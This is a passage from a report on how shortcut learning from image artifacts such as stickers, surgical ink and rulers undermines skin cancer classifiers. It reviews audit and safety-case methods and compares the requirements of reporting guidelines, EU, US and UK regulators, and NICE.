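The pairs of real photographs are harder to collect, but they matter because a digitally inserted patch may look different from a real one. If a clinic photographed 50 melanomas with and without a patch and no diagnosis changed, the true rate of changed diagnoses could still be as high as 6%. An inspection method such as ICON could add evidence that the network does not use patches, but it could not replace counting changed diagnoses.

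### The medical algorithmic audit

The people who make a safety case usually want to use the system, so they may overlook evidence against it. Liu and colleagues describe an audit that focuses on errors. They adapted it from Raji and colleagues' general method for auditing AI and intend it for developers and hospitals.

The auditor first defines what the program is for and what effect it should have on patients, then maps the program, the clinical pathway and the ways each could go wrong. For each possible failure, the auditor scores its severity, its likelihood and how easily staff would detect it, and combines these scores into a "risk priority number", which is used only to rank the risks. Liu and colleagues warn against using it to measure safety or to set a cut-off for acceptable risk.

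In the third step, "artifact collection", the auditor gathers artifacts, which here means documents and materials such as earlier test results, descriptions of the data and, if possible, the model itself. The auditor then tests the program and, in the final step, decides what to do about the failures.

To test a classifier, the auditor looks for patterns in individual errors, compares results between groups of patients or images, and tries difficult or altered inputs. Liu and colleagues suggest checking patients with surgical marks on the skin as one such group. They also count a correct answer as an error if the program clearly reached it in a flawed way, so flagging a melanoma because of purple ink would be an error, although an accuracy test would count it as correct.

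Lauren Oakden-Rayner carried out an example audit of a program that finds hip fractures on X-rays. The program's overall error rate was 2.5%, but many of the errors involved patients with abnormal bones or joints. Oakden-Rayner then labelled all such cases and found an error rate of 50% among them. No one had planned to check this group. If further monitoring confirmed the problem, hospitals could stop using the program for these patients.

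Another of the paper's examples is a program for detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, and the program had an AUC of 0.94 for images with drains and 0.77 for images without. It seems to have learned to recognise the drain, which is of little help to undiagnosed patients. However, part of the gap may have another cause, because the two groups contain different patients.

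A developer who finds a problem can retrain the model or change its decision threshold, while a hospital can add human checks, change how staff take pictures, restrict the model's use or stop using it. Liu and colleagues recommend considering "hard stop" thresholds, which are performance levels below which the hospital immediately withdraws the model. Agreeing on these levels in advance avoids having to negotiate what is acceptable after a bad result.

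Auditors usually do not need the model's code, because most useful tests require only submitting new images and seeing the answers. Liu and colleagues consider access to the complete training data a low priority, since errors on training images reveal little about errors in use. However, the training data can show which artifacts the model could have used as shortcuts. A developer that cannot share the images could still publish how often rulers, ink and patches appear with each diagnosis.

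Liu and colleagues do not specify exactly who should carry out the audits, but they recommend that developers and hospitals do it together because few people have both the clinical and computing skills required. A joint audit gives hospitals access to technical knowledge, but it also gives the developer influence over a test of its own product.

### A Z-Inspection of a skin lesion classifier

In a Z-Inspection, experts from many fields examine an AI system's ethical, legal and technical problems. Zicari and colleagues (2021), in *Co-Design of a Trustworthy AI System in Healthcare*, applied the method to exAID, a prototype from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. The prototype adds explanations to an existing skin cancer classifier by reporting which features from a dermatologists' checklist are present and marking them on the image.

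The team had 35 members, including dermatologists, philosophers, lawyers, social scientists and engineers. In three online workshops, they discussed who might use the system and for what purpose. They then worked separately in groups of three to five, so that the groups would not influence each other, and compared their conclusions afterwards. They treated the system's stated aim as a claim and looked for evidence for and against it, much as in a safety case.

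The assessors found that the training data greatly limited where the system could be used. Because the data contained no images of dark skin, they judged the prototype suitable only for Fitzpatrick types I to III. The data also lacked images of moles on the genitals, the nails or the lining of the mouth, and of skin with tattoos, scars or burns. The assessors asked what would prevent people from using the system outside these limits, but did not settle on an answer.

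The dermatologists and the specialists in evidence-based medicine disagreed about whether finding more melanomas would help patients. Some melanomas would never spread or cause harm, and doctors cannot yet tell which ones. Zicari and colleagues cite an Australian estimate that 54% of melanoma diagnoses in women and 58% in men in 2012 were overdiagnoses of this kind. The dermatologists regarded removing a small lesion as a minor harm and a late diagnosis as a serious one. Before supporting screening, the specialists in evidence-based medicine wanted strong evidence that earlier detection reduces illness or deaths. The patient representative objected that only patients can judge whether a harm is small.

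This disagreement shows why sensitivity alone cannot support a safety case for screening healthy people. Pathology can confirm that a program found a melanoma, but not that finding it helped the patient. The safety case would also need evidence about deaths, serious illness and unnecessary treatment.

The exAID engineers had not considered overdiagnosis before the discussions, and afterwards they changed their description of the system's aim. Early assessment can therefore influence a design before it becomes hard to change. But the process does not grant approval, no group of patients took part, and the prototype had not been through a clinical trial. The experts noted the known bias in ISIC images but did not test whether the classifier relied on artifacts.

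### Blending images to find where the answer changes

Expert discussion cannot show how a particular network behaves. Byfield, Poulett and colleagues (2023), in *MedISure*, borrowed a technique called boundary testing from ordinary software engineering, where faults often occur near the point at which a program should switch from one answer to another. They blend two images from different classes, pixel by pixel, and record when the network changes its answer:

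Blended image = α × (image from class A) + (1 − α) × (image from class B)

Here α is class A's share of the blend, between 0 and 1. If the network classifies the blend as B at α = 0.48 and as A at α = 0.50, the boundary for that pair is 0.49. The auditor makes many blends of each pair and plots two curves, one of where the boundaries fall and one of where the errors occur. Byfield and colleagues expect both curves to be roughly symmetrical around 0.5 if the network handles the classes equally well. The test needs only the network's final classifications, so it works on commercial products.

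They first tried it on brain scans. The test set had 21 images with a tumour and 17 without. They made 60 blends of each pair of images, one with a tumour and one without, which gave 21 × 17 × 60 = 21,420 images. For a network with 97% accuracy, most boundaries were slightly below 0.5, which they interpreted as a small tendency to report tumours that were not there. For a network with 71% accuracy, the average boundary was near 0.3 and the errors were less symmetrical.

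Byfield and colleagues interpret the boundary at 0.3 as a bias towards "no tumour". This conflicts with their reading of the more accurate network, where they take a boundary slightly below 0.5 to mean that the network reports tumours too readily. By that reading, a boundary at 0.3 should indicate a stronger bias towards reporting tumours. The test detected an imbalance, but the paper leaves its direction unclear.

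Another test compared two classes at a time in a breast cancer network with three classes (normal, benign and malignant) and 80% accuracy. For pairs that included a normal image, the average boundary was close to 0.5, but some boundaries clustered in blends that were 80 to 100% normal. For some images that the network classified as normal, adding a small amount of another class was therefore enough to change the classification, which the average alone would not have shown.

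A network can have a symmetrical boundary and still rely on a shortcut. Suppose every melanoma image in a collection has purple ink of strength 1, every nevus image has none, and the network measures only the ink. A blend with a melanoma share of α then has ink of strength α. If the network classifies a blend as melanoma whenever the ink strength exceeds 0.5, its output changes at exactly α = 0.5 for every pair. The curve would look perfect even though the network ignores the lesion.

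An auditor could expose this network by blending only images without ink, because the network's answer would then never change. The auditor could also add the same sticker in the same place to both images. The sticker would stay at full strength in the blend because α + (1 − α) = 1, so any movement of the boundary would come from the sticker. Byfield and colleagues tried neither test, and they present their method as an addition to other quality tests.

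### Proposals from 2025

AMLAS covers the model but not the whole service around it. Habli and colleagues proposed the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument to connect the two. It combines an ethics argument, a safety argument for the wider system, and an AMLAS argument for any model built for a specific purpose. If the system uses a general-purpose model, such as a chatbot, a further argument covers that model's capabilities and safeguards.

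The ethical argument for a dermoscopic service would have to address choices that testing the model cannot settle. For example, sending every patient with dark skin to a dermatologist protects them from a program that has little evidence to support its use on their skin type, but it may make them wait longer than other patients. Under the BIG argument, the hospital must justify this trade-off to the people it affects, but the argument does not determine which choice is right.

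*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, November 2025) proposes the Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework. NHS safety standards already require a hazard log and a clinical safety case, but they do not specify how to document an AI model's reasoning. The framework adds explanations to these documents at five points: when identifying hazards, checking the model, evaluating it with clinicians, justifying the remaining risks and monitoring it in use.

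In a skin clinic, a heat map that highlighted a ruler could lead to an entry in the hazard log. After installation, staff could check whether the maps began to highlight different parts of the images, which might reveal a change before biopsy results did. The framework is useful for finding hazards, but heat maps have limits, so a map that highlights only the mole should not be enough to close a hazard. Gigiu illustrates the framework with a simulated warning system for sepsis, so the framework's effect in a real hospital is unknown.

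### Objections to safety cases

Critics argue that a safety case can become paperwork that confirms what its writers already believe. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan highlighted this danger. A company that needs approval for its product has a reason to choose favourable evidence, and a long, well-organised document can make a weak argument look convincing.

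Several of the practices described above make this harder. Writers can set the pass limit before the test, keep the verification images away from developers and ask an outside auditor to look for failures. In the patch example, the limit would have rejected a network that its developers had already improved. But these practices work only if someone has the power to stop the project after a bad result. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but acknowledge that critics have found little robust evidence that this form of regulation works.

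Unknown artifacts are a more difficult problem. A safety case can list patches, rulers and ink and still miss a slight colour cast from one hospital's camera. Reviewing individual errors can uncover unexpected groups of cases, as it did with hip fractures, and tests at hospitals with different equipment can reveal a problem before anyone knows its cause. Neither method can prove that no other shortcut exists, so the safety case should limit its claim to the equipment and procedures that the team has tested, and the team should test again when a new camera is introduced.

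Cost is a serious concern for small companies and hospitals, but some of the work can be reused. Argument templates carry over between products, and the same 300 melanomas can be used to test many different stickers. Habli and colleagues also expect more detailed arguments for more critical, novel and uncertain systems, so a program that advises a dermatologist could need less evidence than one that discharges patients alone. The hospital would still have to show that dermatologists catch the program's mistakes. PROVE-AI provides little evidence on this because its program cleared only three melanomas.

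## What reporting guidelines, regulators and health services require

Before a hospital considers buying a skin cancer program, the developer may have published studies under a reporting guideline, obtained a regulator's permission to sell it and met the health service's own conditions. Few of these requirements mention objects in the photograph. One way to compare them is to ask whether each would have exposed a network that treats a coloured patch as a sign of a harmless mole, like the one Nauta and colleagues tested, or one that treats surgical ink as a sign of melanoma.

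### What researchers have to disclose

A reporting guideline lists what researchers should include when they publish a study. The most relevant one here is CLEAR Derm, a 25-item checklist from ISIC's AI working group, which Daneshjou, Barata and colleagues (2021) present in *Checklist for Evaluation of Image-Based Artificial Intelligence Reports in Dermatology*. Its second item covers artifacts and gives pen markings as an example. The accompanying text adds rulers, hair, tattoos, lighting and colour calibration, and states that "image artifacts and their distributions in the data used should be described". Researchers should also report accuracy "stratified according to demographic information and image artifacts if possible".

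A paper using Nauta's selection of images could accurately describe the artifacts, reporting that 41% of the images in both the training and test sets contain a patch, without mentioning that all the images with patches are benign. Under CLEAR Derm, papers should report how common each artifact and each diagnosis is, but the guideline does not explicitly call for reporting how often each artifact occurs with each diagnosis.

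Separate accuracy figures for images with and without a patch would have revealed much more. Nauta's network had a specificity of 99.9% on benign images with a patch and 53.7% on those without. There would have been no sensitivity figure for images with a patch, because none of them showed a cancer, and any reviewer would want that gap explained. The same breakdown could reveal a network that raises false alarms over ink. The phrase "if possible" is the weak point, since a team that has not labelled its artifacts can say that separate figures were not possible.

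CLEAR Derm also encourages developers to publish their algorithm or offer a web page where others can submit images. This may be its most useful item for finding shortcuts, because outsiders could run tests the developers had not thought of, such as pasting a patch beside a melanoma to see whether the output changes.

STARD-AI covers diagnostic accuracy studies in all branches of medicine. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) describes a process involving more than 240 people, which added or modified 18 items in the older STARD list. Under the guideline, researchers should name the devices that captured the data, say whether they fixed the threshold in advance, and explain how an external test set differs from the training data. These details would help a sceptical reader assess the results.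 But no item mentions artifacts, and the item on bias covers only "algorithmic bias and fairness assessments if undertaken", so a team can comply without ever checking whether its model relies on a shortcut.

Authors can also leave the item on error analysis and bias blank. In one completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, for a study of acoustic data, the researchers gave a location in the paper for most items but not for this one.

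The STANDING Together recommendations deal with the dataset itself. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) lists 18 for people who compile health datasets and 11 for people who use them. Compilers should say where the data came from, which groups of people are missing, how they assigned the labels, and "how bias may be introduced by the acquisition and processing of data". If they are unsure whether a limitation matters, they should disclose it.

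Such documentation would probably have come closest to exposing the patches at the source. If the patches did come from the study of children's moles, a note saying so would have warned every team that downloaded the images. Alderman and colleagues point out that only the people who built a dataset know some of its limitations, and this looks like a good example.

Such a document is less likely to cover pen marks. The Archive's curators receive images from many hospitals and may not know why a nurse circled a mole. The recommendations also focus on patient groups, so a curator could carefully record age, sex and skin tone but overlook pen marks.

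All three guidelines govern what researchers disclose, so a study can comply with them even if its program is unsafe. The CLEAR Derm checklist has a column for marking each description as present or absent, so a paper reporting 19% sensitivity for lesions beside a patch would earn the same mark as one reporting 95%. The guidelines are also voluntary unless a journal, funder or regulator requires them.

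Individual papers suggest that compliance is inconsistent. CLEAR Derm asks authors to describe possible leaks between training and test images and to say whether the two come from similar sources. Few of the papers in Cassidy's survey that combined ISIC datasets mentioned removing duplicates, but the checklist was not yet available to them. It was available by 2026, when *Integrating features of radiomics and CNN models for early skin cancer detection* described a random fifth of the ISIC 2019 images as an independent test. Measuring the compliance rate would require checking a representative set of papers item by item.

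### Device classes and the AI Act in the European Union

A company needs a CE mark to sell a medical device in the EU, and the evidence required for the mark depends on the device's class. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, the class of diagnostic software depends on how much harm a decision based on its output could cause.

| Possible result of a decision based on the software | Class |
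|---|---|
| Death or irreversible damage to health | III |
| Serious deterioration in health, or surgery | IIb |
| Less serious harm from a decision about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |

Most other software is in Class I, where makers generally declare their own compliance. Makers of devices in Class IIa or above need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess devices.

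Class III devices receive the closest inspection. The notified body examines each product's technical file, including the clinical evidence. This evidence must normally come from a clinical investigation, although the regulation allows exceptions. The maker must also publish a summary of the device's safety and performance, and update its safety report at least once a year. DERM, which could wrongly discharge a patient with a melanoma, has a Class III mark.

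The regulation's general rules on risk apply to rulers and ink, although it does not mention them. Makers have to identify foreseeable hazards and first try to remove them by design, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on warnings to users. An assessor could reasonably ask why DERM relies on a written warning about ink, stickers and rulers instead of detecting them.

A Class III review could reveal that a model relies on patches in the images, but the CE mark alone does not show whether anyone tested for this. Hospitals cannot easily find out, because technical files are confidential.

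The EU's AI Act adds duties more specific to this problem. Developers of "high-risk" systems must examine their data for biases that could affect health and safety, show that the system is accurate and robust, keep automatic logs, allow for human oversight and monitor the system in use. A link between patches and benign diagnoses is such a bias, but as with the other rules, the developer decides which biases to look for.

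These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices, according to the European Parliament's summary and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, the duties begin on 2 December 2027. Under the Act's transitional rules, systems already on sale when the duties begin are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly.

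MedTech Europe (2026), which represents device makers, wanted more than a delay. It argued that makers should meet the AI requirements through the device regulations alone, instead of under two laws in parallel. Negotiators refused in May 2026 and kept medical devices in the high-risk category. The argument continues over a separate revision of the device rules, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) reports that this proposal would make the device rules the main framework. For finding shortcuts, keeping the duty to examine training data matters more than which law contains it.

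### FDA routes and DermaSensor

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has three main routes to market for medical devices. Under the 510(k) route, a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. When the FDA accepts a device this way, it sets rules for that type of device, and later products can use the accepted device for comparison. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the company must provide its own evidence of safety and effectiveness.

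Showing that a new device is equivalent to an older one may not reveal a fault that both share. Suppose an authorised program relies partly on ink markings, and a competitor's program matches its sensitivity and specificity on images from similar clinics. The results could match because both programs rely on the ink. The FDA can ask for further tests, but someone there has to suspect the problem first.

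Górecki, Tatka and Brusey (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis*, call DermaSensor the first AI-powered dermatological device to receive FDA approval. The agency authorised it in January 2024 through the De Novo route. Its software analyses how skin tissue scatters light from a handheld probe that a doctor places on the lesion, rather than analysing dermoscopic images.

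The FDA limited DermaSensor to doctors who are not dermatologists, and to patients aged 40 or over with a lesion that already looks suspicious. The result may help the doctor decide whether to refer the patient, but it should not be the only basis for a diagnosis. The FDA also required the company to test the device further after release, including in patient groups with few melanomas in the original studies. These conditions address misuse and gaps in the evidence on patients, but they offer little guidance on photographic artifacts because the device is a probe that takes no photographs. A ruler beside the mole cannot affect its reading, although ink on the lesion could change how the lesion absorbs light.

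Regulating dermoscopic networks is also difficult because companies retrain them. The FDA addresses this with a predetermined change control plan, which a company submits with its original application. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, the tests each new version must pass, and how the changes could affect safety. If a new version stays within the plan and passes the tests, the company can release it without another application.

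Depending on its tests, such a plan could catch a shortcut or preserve it. If every version is tested on the same stored images from the same clinics, a network that learns to use ink will pass each time. If the plan includes an insertion test, which adds patches and ink to images, the company has to show again that each new version does not respond to them. The company proposes the tests and the FDA decides whether they are good enough, so the time to ask for an insertion test is before the first release.

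### The MHRA and the National Commission

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices. British device law still follows older European rules, which put much diagnostic software in Class I, and Great Britain also accepts devices with a CE mark. Makers can therefore sell many AI products in Britain by declaring for themselves that the products comply. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports concern that this leaves their risks and benefits poorly understood.

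The concern comes from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in September 2025. The Commission published its final recommendations on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises the main ones:

- New AI models would start under close supervision, like learner drivers with L-plates, and earn fuller authorisation by performing well in real use.
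- Regulators would require continuous monitoring throughout a product's life.
- Members of the public could search for safety information about a particular device, including adverse incidents.
- The MHRA would gain stronger enforcement powers.

HTN adds that these powers would include fines, and that contracts would have to specify which risk controls the manufacturer and the hospital are each responsible for. The Commission also wants a way for the MHRA to approve planned changes to a model in advance, much like the FDA's plans. None of this is law, and MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) says that a government-wide response will follow separately.

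Continuous monitoring could easily miss a failure caused by an image artifact if it tracked only overall accuracy. The MHRA's (2026) summary of 761 responses to the Commission's call for evidence quotes a more promising suggestion from an unnamed public body, that monitoring should include "root-cause analysis of errors, false negatives and near-misses". Someone doing that analysis would see the stickers when they opened the images behind a run of missed melanomas.

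### NICE's conditions and the NHS safety standards

The NHS does not have to use a device just because it is approved for sale. In August 2024, NICE's draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), called for more research on DERM and Moleanalyzer-Pro before the NHS could use either. The final guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), allows hospitals to use DERM for three years while they and the company collect more evidence. NICE left out Moleanalyzer-Pro because that product is designed to help doctors decide whether to do a biopsy, not to sort urgent referrals.

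As conditions of the permission, NICE requires a second read for people with black or brown skin and regular monitoring of DERM's accuracy. The company must also confirm every year that the evidence is being generated. Skin Analytics says that DERM's certification already covers discharging patients of all skin types. NICE's second-read requirement is stricter, which shows that a health service can ask for more than the regulator did. NICE updated its evidence plan in March 2026 but kept the recommendations.

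In its 2025 guidance, NICE asks for evidence on accuracy, skin tone, the number of appointments saved and how many lesions DERM can assess. It does not ask for evidence of accuracy on images with ink, stickers or rulers, so the three-year evaluation could meet all of NICE's stated needs without adding evidence on how these artifacts affect DERM.

The second read is the safeguard most likely to catch such an error, because a sticker that lowers the software's score is unlikely to reassure a dermatologist looking at the same picture. If dermatologists kept overruling discharges of lesions with stickers beside them, a hospital that recorded the reasons would notice the pattern. But the hospital can end the second read once it is confident in the software, and would then have no such protection against a sticker that staff start using a year later.

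Two NHS standards on clinical risk also apply in England. DCB0129 covers the manufacturer of a health IT system, and DCB0160 covers the organisation that installs and uses it. Both require a hazard log, a written safety case explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable, and a qualified clinician to oversee the work. NICE requires DERM to pass the NHS's Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, which include compliance with DCB0129.

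DCB0160 is the requirement most closely tied to how a particular clinic takes its photographs. A nurse who knows that colleagues circle moles in purple ink can have this entered in the hazard log, and the hospital must then decide how to respond. But the standard does not prescribe a test. The hospital could close the entry by telling staff to photograph lesions before marking them, without checking how the software responds when someone forgets. Combining the standards with a method such as AMLAS, which requires measurable limits and evidence for each, would make it harder to skip that check.

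### How apps reach the public

When a person downloads a skin cancer app themselves, no hospital keeps a hazard log for it. Whether medical device law covers the app depends largely on what the maker says it is for, because the law applies to products intended for a medical purpose. HTN reports that, under the MHRA's recent guidance on software that records consultations, products meant only to transcribe or summarise a conversation are not medical devices under the current rules. Similarly, an app sold as a diary for photographs of moles may fall outside device law, while one that calculates a cancer risk from the same photographs should be covered.

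An app that does count as a device may still face little outside review. In Britain, its maker may be able to declare it Class I. In the EU, the 2017 regulation puts diagnostic apps in a higher class, but some products that makers declared Class I under the old rules can stay on sale until the end of 2028 if they meet certain conditions. App stores can also list a product before any regulator has looked at it, so a regulator has to find it and act afterwards. People can also upload a picture of a mole to a general-purpose chatbot that nobody sells as a diagnostic tool.

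This gap has practical consequences because none of the ten apps in the Northwestern study met both accuracy benchmarks. CLEAR Derm suggests that programs for patients at home may need to meet stricter expectations than those that advise a dermatologist, but under the present system the home programs often face looser ones. At its third meeting, the National AI Commission discussed oversight of products sold directly to consumers. Its final report recommends a clearer definition of a medical device and a classification system that deals with the limits of self-declaration.

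A shortcut in such an app could go unnoticed for a long time. People photograph their moles on towels, beside coins and under bathroom lights, and a user the app wrongly reassures may never report the mistake to the company.

### Proof before release or monitoring afterwards

People who want stricter proof before release point to the harm a missed melanoma can cause. The lay members of NICE's committee worried about early use of AI without a professional checking the result. HTN reports that 61% of those who answered the National Commission's call for evidence thought current requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient, and 65% wanted more monitoring after release. The respondents chose to take part, so these figures do not represent the public, but they show that many people want both stricter proof and more monitoring. One industry organisation warned that "excessively burdensome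 frameworks may hinder the advancement of AI technologies".

The case for earlier release rests mainly on the shortage of dermatologists. NICE cites a 2021 report that found 659 consultant dermatologists in the English NHS, 159 full-time vacancies, and at least ten NHS trusts with no consultant. Only about 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer. According to a comment in NICE's *Consultation comments and responses*, urgent referrals were growing by 11% a year, which would double them in under seven years. NHS England reports that in 2023/24, about 120,000 people on the urgent pathway waited longer than the 28-day standard to have cancer diagnosed or ruled out. Delaying a useful program also harms patients, including people with painful conditions such as psoriasis who wait behind the urgent cases.

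A second read is one way to have early release with more protection, and NICE's figures allow a rough estimate of its price. NICE's external assessors thought that a second read could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. Among 1,000 urgent referrals with 60 cancers, that would cut the number of missed cancers from 3 to 1.2. If DERM clears 42% of the patients without cancer, as the company's economic model assumes, a dermatologist would have to review about 398 proposed discharges. At £8.20 each, the cost per extra cancer found is

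(398 × £8.20) / 1.8 ≈ £1,800

This leaves out the cost of further appointments for harmless lesions that the second reader sends back, but the fee itself is modest. The dermatologist's time is the scarce resource, and the hospital bought the software to save it.

The shortage is a good reason to accept some uncertainty that only wider use can resolve, such as the effect on waiting times. It is a much weaker reason to accept uncertainty about how patches and ink in the images affect diagnoses, because developers can test this on stored images before release, without enrolling patients or using clinic time. A regulator could require developers to submit the results.

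Tests before release cannot cover stickers that come into use later, so monitoring is also necessary. The supervised first stage that the National Commission proposes could combine testing and monitoring if supervisors review images with artifacts separately. They may have few such images to review. If a program handled 250 melanomas during that stage and 4% of their images contained a sticker, supervisors would have only ten melanoma images with stickers.
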